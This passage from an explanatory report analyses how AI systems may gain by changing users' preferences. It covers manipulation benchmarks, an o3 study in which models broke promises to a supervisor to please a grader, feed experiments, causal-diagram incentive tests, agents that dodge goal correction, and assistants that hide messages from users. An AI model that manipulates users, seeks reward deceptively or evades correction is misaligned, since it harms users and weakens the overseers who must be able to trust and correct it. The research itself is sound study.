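| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

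The chatbots changed shoppers' beliefs but not their preferences, which the experimenters had fixed by assigning each shopper a requirement. Hindsight works well here because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. If a chatbot persuaded someone to stop caring about resolution, they might be just as happy with the wrong television afterwards. In Bob's case, real hindsight would be harmful, because Bob would give the rating after he had been influenced.

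Simulated hindsight could do better. If natural Bob watched a simulation of his future before seeing any conspiracy videos, he would still judge it by his original preferences. But in Liang and colleagues' method, the rater sees the simulated outcome after talking with the chatbot. If the conversation has already changed what the rater wants, the rater will judge the outcome by those changed preferences.

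### Testing frontier models for manipulation

The chatbots in those experiments were small, but Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios. They define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. In one task, the model sells a product, sometimes a defective one, and answers a scripted buyer's questions. In another, it sorts a person's email under hidden instructions to keep messages on a certain topic from that person. Zaman and colleagues varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how strong the incentives were and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

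Zaman and colleagues found that a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when acting as a seller. They conclude that models don't have a stable tendency to manipulate.

The measures may explain part of this. In a game about sharing a common pool, the score depends on how little the model contributes, and a model can contribute little without misleading anyone. In a committee task, the score compares the model's private ratings of the candidates before any discussion, when the model has not yet been able to influence the other members. Rankings based on such different behaviour might disagree even if each model had a consistent tendency to deceive. With only six models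 to rank, the individual correlations are also very noisy.

The circumstances that mattered most also differed between tasks. The largest effect usually came from instructions and incentives when the model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do or by acting against someone's interests, and from the difficulty of succeeding honestly when it could gain by distorting facts. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that instructions and incentives would matter most in the email task, but the overall difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant after accounting for the small number of tasks. In the email task, Claude hid almost nothing even when its instructions permitted manipulation, while most of the other models hid a good deal.

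The targets were other models and scripted characters, so no person's preferences or beliefs changed. The researchers also trained no models themselves, so their results show what already trained models do when manipulation would help them complete a task, but cannot show whether the models learned this behavior from human feedback rewards.

### Models that side with their grader

A model trained to score well may learn to do what its users want or to work out what its grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by giving models false beliefs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained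 one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these two preferences swapped.

Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so almost all of the difference came from it becoming more honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

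Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or company leaders, or the requirements of European law. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, which makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

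The graders in this study were automated, so there was nobody to change, and the models learned to pursue the feedback itself. If a model has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, and its grader is a user, it could seek higher ratings by changing that user. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

### What feeds do to real people

The best evidence that ranking systems can change real people comes from social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions to the right. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump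 unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their policy priorities also became more conservative, but their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, because people kept following those activists after it was switched off. If we treat the chronological feed as the inaction policy, the algorithm influenced people in a way that later inaction did not undo.

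These changes involved real people's priorities, which are close to preferences, and their views about current events, which mix values with beliefs about the facts. The algorithm also made people use X more, but this doesn't show that X gained from changing their opinions. The algorithm may have picked more interesting posts and shifted opinions as a side effect.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. People's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale when the extension pushed down posts expressing hostility to that party or to democratic norms, and fell by 2.5 points when it added such posts. We would count these feelings as part of a preference state,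 but the system earned no reward for changing them because the researchers had fixed the ranking rule in advance.

The study gives little evidence that a feed trained on engagement would be rewarded for making people more hostile. Neither change significantly affected engagement, and the hostile posts attracted no more of it than other political posts did. Political posts did attract more than non-political ones, so a feed could end up showing more hostility merely by showing more politics.

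*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test on X, Facebook and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Over six months, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The effect on the broader measure of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations, and most of the other outcomes, including well-being and knowledge of the news, did not change. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 22 and 12 seconds.

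If polarised people reliably used social media more, reducing polarisation should have reduced the time users spent on all three platforms. The rise on X is evidence against such a simple rule, but not strong evidence, because the alternative feeds changed what people saw as well as how they felt. People can spend more time on a new feed because its posts are better or because they themselves have changed, and we can't tell which from total time spent.

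A more telling sign would be a feed that gives up clicks now to gain more from the same people later, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. A platform could look for this by training one recommender on months of each user's activity and another on single visits, and checking whether the first makes unpopular recommendations that increase clicks only after users' tastes have shifted. None of the three field experiments made that comparison.

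## How can a causal diagram show that an agent has a reason to change someone's preferences?

Comparing trained recommenders takes months of user data, and by then the recommenders may have changed the users. A designer can do part of this comparison before training anything by drawing an influence diagram, which shows what affects what. Decision analysts use these diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict which things a system will benefit from controlling if it pursues its objective competently.

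### Nodes, arrows and information links

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, stands for what the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for something the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, the agent maximises their sum. Every other variable is a chance node, usually a circle. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and arrows never form a loop. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable's value before it chooses.

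*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories to eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on the user's tracker. The program observes only the step count, so the diagram has an information link from the step count to the decision but none from physical activity.

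The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. It uses a model of the user's original opinions, and the posts may change those opinions. The table lists the arrows in this design and in a redesign that rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

| Arrow | Reward from real clicks | Reward from predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of opinions | Yes | Yes |
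| Model of opinions → posts (information link) | Yes | Yes |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Posts → influenced opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Posts → reward | Yes | Yes |
| Influenced opinions → reward | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions → reward | No | Yes |

### The path test

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the effect of its decision on that variable changes its reward. The variable must therefore matter to the reward, and the agent must be able to affect it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that an earlier definition left out the second condition. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it could not do so.

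The formal definition compares two versions of events. In the first, the agent follows an optimal policy and everything takes its course. In the second, the agent makes the same choice, but the variable $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other option $d$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a situation the agent might face and an option $d$ for which the expected utilities differ:

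$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{pa}_D]$$

Here $U$ is total utility, $\text{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U_{X_d}$ is total utility in the second version.

Nobody needs to calculate this to apply the graphical test. A diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to a utility node. In the first design, the path is

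$$\text{posts}\rightarrow\text{influenced opinions}\rightarrow\text{clicks}$$

so the recommender may gain by changing the user's opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, which would give the recommender a reason to stir up strong emotions. The original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the posts, so they fail the test.

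In the redesign, the posts still affect opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the reward. The remaining path goes directly from the posts to the predicted clicks, so the recommender still has a reason to choose posts that the original user would like.

One half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent chooses. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ cannot change the utility. For the other half, Carey and colleagues show how to build a case with the incentive from any diagram that has such a path. Each variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice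 of 0, the agent would get a utility of 0.

### Putting numbers on the arrows

The arrows don't show how large an effect is, or even whether it is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every node except the decision a structural function, which calculates the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random factor of its own. The random factors stand for everything the diagram leaves out. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy.

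Suppose the recommender has two options, political posts ($D=1$) and apolitical ones ($D=0$). Political posts leave half of users agitated and the other half as they were. Let $E$ be 1 for a user of the first kind and 0 for the second, and let $O$ be 1 if the user ends up agitated. The structural functions are

$$O=D\times E \qquad\qquad U=4-D+5\,O$$

where $U$ is the number of clicks in a session. Users like political posts slightly less, which costs one click, but agitated users click five more times on whatever they see.

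Apolitical posts earn 4 clicks. Political posts earn $3+5\times\tfrac12=5.5$ on average, so the recommender shows those. We can check for the incentive by keeping the political posts but giving each user the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. Nobody is agitated, and clicks fall to 3. The recommender therefore gains 2.5 clicks by changing users' opinions, and without that gain it would do better with apolitical posts.

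In the redesign, the reward for showing posts to a calm user is $4-D$, the predicted number of clicks from someone who stays calm. The recommender therefore chooses apolitical posts, and the company gives up an average of 1.5 clicks per session.

This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. If the company instead trained it on records of whole sessions, the predictor would learn that political posts earn 5.5 clicks, because past users became agitated. The recommender would then show political posts to everyone, as before. The design would still pass the test, because no arrow would lead from the present user's opinions to the reward. Carey and colleagues warn that when one variable acts as a proxy for another, an incentive to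 control the first can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the second.

If the company retrained its model of the user's opinions after each session, a new path would lead from the posts to the changed opinions, then to the updated model, and then to later predicted clicks. The redesign therefore depends on scoring by the opinions the user had at the start. The next section covers the drawbacks of freezing preferences in this way.

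### Cutting the path in the other place

A designer could also break the path before it reaches the person. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how this works for a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. If people act on its answers, the system may gain by making self-fulfilling predictions, such as forecasting a bankruptcy that happens because investors believed the forecast.

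As a remedy, Stuart Armstrong proposes tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system gets no reward for it, so no arrow leads to the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from it to the world, and the system is scored against what later happens.

This is possible because whether a company goes bankrupt doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the forecast. It is much harder for a recommender, since we have to show someone a post to observe whether they would click on it. The designer has to replace the real click with a prediction, so the quality of that prediction matters.

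### What the test leaves open

If the diagram is right and has no path, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, though. If the 5 in the formula for clicks were a 0, agitation would not affect the reward, but the diagram could stay the same. Everitt and colleagues expect such exceptions to be rare, by analogy with a theorem about statistical dependence in causal graphs. The diagram also doesn't show whether the gain is 2.5 clicks or a thousandth of a click, so a designer who finds a path still has to work out how large the incentive is.

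A diagram that omits an arrow can give false reassurance. Designers usually know what their reward depends on because they chose it, but they may know much less about what affects a person's opinions. A diagram also cannot show an incentive to change a user's mood if the designer draws a single arrow from posts to clicks and leaves mood out. These diagrams are also awkward for situations where an early event changes which variables affect each other later.

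The theorem covers a single decision, while most of the agents in earlier sections act repeatedly. It can still be applied to them by treating the agent's whole policy as one decision, or by examining one action at a time with a fixed rule for choosing the later actions, which then become chance nodes. Farquhar and colleagues used the second method to prove their result about MONA, which trains an agent on immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action through later states to later rewards, all of which count as utility for that action. With MONA, an action still affects later states, but only its immediate reward and approval count as utility, and no path leads to these from later states. If training also credited the action with later approval, there would again be paths from the action through later states to utility.

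The test also assumes that the agent is good at maximising its reward. A weak recommender might never learn that agitating users increases its reward. The test is therefore more useful for warning about what better training could produce than for describing a particular system.

### Incentives and side effects

An agent can change a variable even if it has no instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose the redesigned recommender serves a calm user who likes politics, for whom the predicted number of clicks is $4+D$. The prediction is 5 clicks for political posts and 4 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows political posts, and half of such users become agitated. Their agitation does not raise the predicted number of clicks. It is a side effect of showing them what they originally liked.

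In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman criticised the redesigned recommender. A reply to their post agreed that an agent may still influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it.

Carroll and colleagues would say that the objective creates an incentive to influence this user. If we treat showing apolitical posts as inaction, the only optimal policy makes the user's opinions develop differently than they would under inaction, which is enough to meet their definition.

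The definitions can also disagree the other way round. One case is the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, with the real-time objective, two steps, and the system's whole plan treated as one decision. The best plan is to do nothing, which scores 20, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition there is no incentive to influence Bob. But if the system did nothing and Bob's preferences still changed as though it had shown him a video at each step, he would score the second step at −100 and the total would fall to −90. Bob's preferences affect the reward and the system can affect them, so it does have an instrumental control incentive on them.

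Carroll and colleagues' definition seems more relevant to someone deciding whether to release a system, since users are just as agitated when the agitation is accidental. The diagram is more useful for predicting what will happen as the system improves. A recommender that benefits from agitation will do better by finding posts that agitate people more, while the redesigned recommender gains nothing from such posts unless users also like them.

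### Intention and deception on the same diagrams

An agent may have an incentive to control a variable without choosing its action for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines intention separately. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent.

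For example, suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys somebody else's car in the process. If he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The full definition also covers cases where several outcomes together provide the reason for an action, and it excludes any outcome that isn't needed to provide that reason.

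The first recommender showed political posts and earned 5.5 clicks. If users were guaranteed to become just as agitated after apolitical posts, those posts would earn $4+2.5=6.5$, so it intended to agitate them. The three definitions give different combinations of answers in the cases so far:

| Case | Control incentive on preferences | Incentive to influence | Intends the resulting preferences |
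|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks, user dislikes political posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted clicks, user likes political posts | No | Yes | No |
| Bob over two steps | Yes | No | No |

Guaranteeing that Bob would keep his original preferences would not make the videos any more attractive to the system, because natural Bob rates each one at −100. The system leaves him alone because he dislikes the videos, not because doing so keeps his preferences unchanged.

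Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the control incentive. An agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision, through the variable representing that outcome, to its utility. For any diagram with such a path, some choice of parameters gives the agent that intention.

Manipulation can occur without a causal path through the user's preferences. In another example, a user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. A recommender that knows the preference can earn the maximum reward by satisfying it or by always showing addictive content. Neither choice affects the user's preference, so a designer who checked only for effects on that preference would find nothing wrong.

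Ward and colleagues also propose inferring intentions from behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this method gives the same answers as the original definition for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain. In one test, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

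Another test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the result is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. To test whether a recommender intends to change preferences, researchers would have to fix the user's later preferences without giving the recommender any other reason to behave differently, which is much easier with simulated users than with real ones.

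Deception needs a diagram with at least two agents, because it involves one agent's effect on what another believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition on which an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In the paper's example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker will attack only if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is to stand its ground even when weak, so that it looks strong. The defender would be content to retreat when weak if the attacker were certain not to attack, which shows that it stands its ground to prevent an attack.

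These definitions are harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model's apparent goal may also come from its prompt, as GPT-4's interest in bananas did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own. The path test avoids this difficulty because it starts from the objective the designer chose, but it can't detect a different objective the system learned in training.

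## Does serving only the preferences a person has now remove the incentive?

The redesigned recommender in the last section, which Everitt and colleagues describe in *Agent Incentives*, earns its reward from a model of the user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. It uses what we can call a frozen preference model. More generally, a designer can score everything an agent does by the preferences the person had at the start, so that no later change of mind affects the score. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective:

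$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_0}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Natural Bob rates every conspiracy video at −100, so a system with this objective does not influence him over any horizon. The objective does not count how much influenced Bob would enjoy the videos.

An agent can also read the person's preferences at every step and use the latest reading to score the whole future. Researchers first studied this version as a way to stop an agent from tampering with its own goal.

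### Rocks and diamonds

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computed their reward. An agent like that can get a high score by making its reward function easier to satisfy. His solution was to have the agent judge possible futures by the reward function it has at present. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, the agent maximises

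$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R_{\theta_k}(s_t)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R_{\theta_t}(s_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\theta_k$ fixes the agent's reward function at step $k$. For the moment, θ belongs to the agent's software and not to a person.

Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and earns points at each step for the objects there. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the value of a rock and a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts out valuing rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on the square that controls it. The user stands on the direct route to the rocks and diamonds, but the agent can walk around the user.

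| Agent | How it judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By whatever reward function it will have at each step | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Foresees its goal changing | By its present reward function, predicting its own later choices | Avoids the user and the control squares, and collects rocks |
| Plans as if its goal will not change | By its present reward function, assuming it will carry out today's plan | Walks past the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |

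Only the last agent does what the user wants. Suppose the agent has time to deliver one object, which will score for 12 steps if the agent takes the direct route and for 10 if it walks round the user. The agent that foresees its goal changing knows that on the direct route it would be corrected and then deliver a diamond. Its present reward function gives a diamond −1 per step, so the direct route would score −12. The detour would bring a rock and score 10, so the agent takes the detour. The agent that ignores the change assumes it will deliver a rock on either route, for a score of 12 or 10. It therefore takes the direct route, is corrected and delivers a diamond.

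### Why the naive planner accepts correction

The two agents that use their present reward function are Strotz's sophisticated and naive planners. The one that foresees its goal changing works backwards from the last step. For each step $k$, and each reward function it might have by then, it finds the action

$$\pi_k(s_k,\theta_k)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m}R_{\theta_k}(s_i)\;\middle|\;s_k,\theta_k,a,\pi_{k+1},\dots,\pi_m\right]$$

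The agent's later selves will choose the policies $\pi_{k+1},\dots,\pi_m$ using their own reward functions. A sophisticated planner likewise decides what to spend this month by taking as given what next month's self will do with the rest.

The other agent picks a single policy $\pi$ for all the remaining steps:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m}R_{\theta_k}(s_i)\;\middle|\;s_k,\pi\right]$$

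It takes the first action of that policy, then solves the problem again at the next step with the reward function it has by then. The naive planner with \$120 does the same. It plans to spend \$30 in the second month but spends \$40 when that month comes.

Spending tastes change as time passes, whereas the agent's goal changes because of where it walks. The user's square is therefore more like the drug in Hammond's example. The sophisticated agent avoids the square because it foresees that stepping there would change its goal, while the naive agent steps onto it expecting its goal to remain collecting rocks.

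Economists count naivety as a defect because it defeats the planner's own plans. Here the planner is an agent with the wrong goal, so we want its plans to fail. This reasoning holds only if the later goal is better. If a software fault or an intruder were about to change the agent's goal, a sophisticated agent would try to prevent the change and a naive one wouldn't. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

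The naive agent also wastes effort. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then clear them out later to make room for diamonds. It doesn't resist correction, but it has no reason to seek it. The user corrects the agent only because they happen to be standing in its way. If the user stood two squares to one side, the agent might collect rocks forever.

A designer may end up with a naive or sophisticated agent without having chosen either. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce naive agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, tend to produce sophisticated ones. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, whereas SARSA learns from what the agent does next.

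### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results rely on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues say would be easy to miss without the causal diagram. Each assumption corresponds to an arrow missing from the diagram.

- *Private*: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
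- *Uninformative*: the reward function carries no information about what the world will do next. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might alter its own goal because the user's reaction would tell it something useful.
- *State-based*: the reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function the agent has by then.

Under all three assumptions, the sophisticated agent's only reason to affect its later reward function is to preserve it. The naive agent has no reason to affect it, and this result needs only the private and state-based assumptions. The proof uses the path test from the last section. In the diagram of the naive agent's plan, no path leads from its later reward function to the rewards it counts.

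The assumptions are plausible when θ is a file on a company's computer, but θ could also be a person's preference state. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent which reapplies the initial-reward objective at every step, with the person's present preferences as the new starting point, is essentially the naive agent. We can therefore ask whether the result still holds when the agent takes its goal from a person's current preferences.

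### People act on what they want

People act on their preferences, so those preferences are not private in this sense. Carroll and colleagues show the consequence in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human and a robot score 25 points for each finished dish. The human also enjoys some jobs more than others, getting θ points for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each soup they deliver. Doing a job increases their taste for it. For example, each onion moves θ halfway to 1.

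Suppose the human starts at θ = 0, caring about deliveries but not onions. They wander into a far corner of the kitchen and, on the way back, could easily drop an onion into a pot. This would help the team's score but raise θ to ½, making them like handling onions more. They might then switch to a division of work in which they deliver fewer soups. That switch would lower the reward of a robot that serves their initial preferences, because its reward counts deliveries but not the pleasure of handling onions. The robot therefore has an incentive to stand between the human and the pot.

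Making the robot naive doesn't remove its incentive to influence the human's preferences, because a naive robot is wrong about its own future choices but can still predict the human's correctly. In the causal diagram, a path now runs from the robot's action to the human's preferences, then to what the human does, and then to a reward scored by the human's original preferences.

An assistant that serves Alice's present wish to eat healthily would have the same incentive. Suppose it orders one of her three daily meals and she chooses the other two. She currently rates a healthy meal at 10 and fast food at 0. If she reads an article that calms her worries about her health, she will choose fast food for both of her meals, which lowers the day's total by 20 points on her present ratings. The assistant can prevent this by hiding the article or by frightening her about her heart. Either would be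 manipulation, even though it would keep her preferences as they are.

The recommender with a frozen preference model has no incentive to influence the user's preferences, because its reward depends only on the posts it shows and a fixed prediction, not on what the user does afterwards. This works for a recommender because a company can judge it by what it recommends. An assistant for healthy eating is of little use unless its client eats well, and what she eats depends on what she wants. If the company rewarded the assistant only for suggesting salads that the original Alice would have approved of, it would gain nothing by frightening her, but it would also have no incentive to get her to eat them.

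The state-based assumption is doubtful for people too. Alice may want to remain someone who looks after her health. Reward functions could capture this wish if they evaluated changes in preferences, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. But that would break the state-based assumption and give the agent a direct reason to control what Alice wants later. She might welcome that if she approved of the methods.

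### Derek, who would hate being a poet

An agent that serves someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences without having an incentive to. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

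An assistant with the initial-reward objective encourages Derek to become a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. Every step of poetry satisfies the ambitious Derek it serves, and it ignores the −10s from his later preferences. The example also works with larger numbers, so an assistant can satisfy someone's initial preferences while making them as miserable as we like, judged by their later ones. The real-time objective, which served Bob so badly, leaves Derek alone.

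The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change in preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. It would do just as well if he loved being a poet. But if he could give up poetry on his own, the assistant would have a reason to prevent that, by keeping him fond of the work or making it hard to leave.

An assistant that checked Derek's preferences at each step would stop encouraging him once he was unhappy. But if his old ambition returned after he gave up poetry, the assistant would start encouraging him again, since it judges each plan by what he wants when it makes the plan.

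Carroll and colleagues think the initial-reward assistant acts wrongly here. They seem right if the −10 is Derek's considered view of his life. They are less clearly right if it records how he feels on a bad morning at his desk, because he knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. An assistant that treated every complaint as a change of heart would be no help to people whose ambitions sometimes made them unhappy.

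### Lock-in, and why asking again may not cure it

The initial-reward objective protected Bob only because he was his ordinary self when the system first read his preferences. If he already believes in conspiracy theories then, the system shows him the videos at every step. If he loses interest, it converts him back, because it still scores everything by what he wanted at the start.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term that other writers use for whole societies whose values become fixed. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, initially approves of. If Charlie approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A lot therefore depends on when the designer first measures the user's preferences. If a company surveyed its users after a month's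 free trial, it would lock in preferences that its product may already have influenced.

A sophisticated agent that reads preferences afresh can also cause lock-in. Suppose a friend is about to convert Bob, and the agent could prevent this by hiding the friend's messages, which would lower natural Bob's score by 20 points. With three steps left, doing nothing at every step would give him a score of 30. A naive agent expects to take no other action whether or not it hides the messages, so it compares 30 with 10 and leaves them alone. A sophisticated agent foresees that once Bob is converted it will show him videos for the last two steps, for a total of −190, so it compares −190 with 10 and hides the messages. Many people would be glad it did. But if the friend were a good teacher who would broaden Bob's interests, and the scores were the same, the agent would hide the teacher's messages too.

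Regularly asking people what they want now can fail to prevent lock-in, however often the system asks. When Bob is influenced, he wants the videos, so the system shows him one, which keeps him influenced, and at the next step he asks for another. His answers are accurate, but the system has helped to produce them. One step of inaction would return him to his ordinary self, who would ask the system to stop. The naive agent, which asks at every step, never chooses inaction because influenced Bob rates it at −100.

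Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a slower process, in which a person's values $V$ adjust to changing circumstances while an assistant pulls them back towards its picture of the person, $M$. The values best suited to the circumstances are $E$, which move at a steady speed $v$:

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)\qquad\qquad\dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

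Here $\dot V$ and $\dot M$ are rates of change, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the person adapts unaided, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. In the long run, the person trails behind $E$ by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the person lags by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 without the assistant. The lag falls to 30 if the assistant learns twice as fast, and to 22 if it copies the person's values afresh at every step. Faster relearning therefore removes most of the added lag but not all of it, because even a fresh copy is one step old.

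The long-run gap between the person and the assistant's picture of them is $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. A company that checked only whether its assistants understood their users would find the same gap whether the assistants were holding people back slightly or severely. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues subjected two populations to the same sudden, extreme change in circumstances. The population with a weak pull soon recovered, but the one with a strong pull remained badly adapted. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because, in this model, people judge an assistant by how well it matches them.

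The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, and doesn't derive this from any objective. It also assumes that $E$ is a good place to end up. If circumstances were pushing everyone towards conspiracy theories, the same lag would protect them. The lag is less severe than what happens to Bob. In the equations for one person and one assistant, both eventually reach $E$ if it stops moving, whereas Bob's system can keep him where he is indefinitely.

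### Should the assistant hold Alice to her word?

Sometimes people ask to be held to their earlier preferences, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. When she asks for fast food, an assistant with the initial-reward objective refuses, because it still judges the order by her original preferences. A naive assistant that uses her current preferences orders the food, and it has taken no precautions beforehand because it expected to keep ordering salads.

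A sophisticated assistant that rechecks Alice's preferences each time it acts would also order the food if it still could. But it would have foreseen the request, and might have closed her accounts with the fast-food chains while she still cared about her health. In effect, it precommits on her behalf, which also prevents it from ordering the food later, when it would be willing to obey her.

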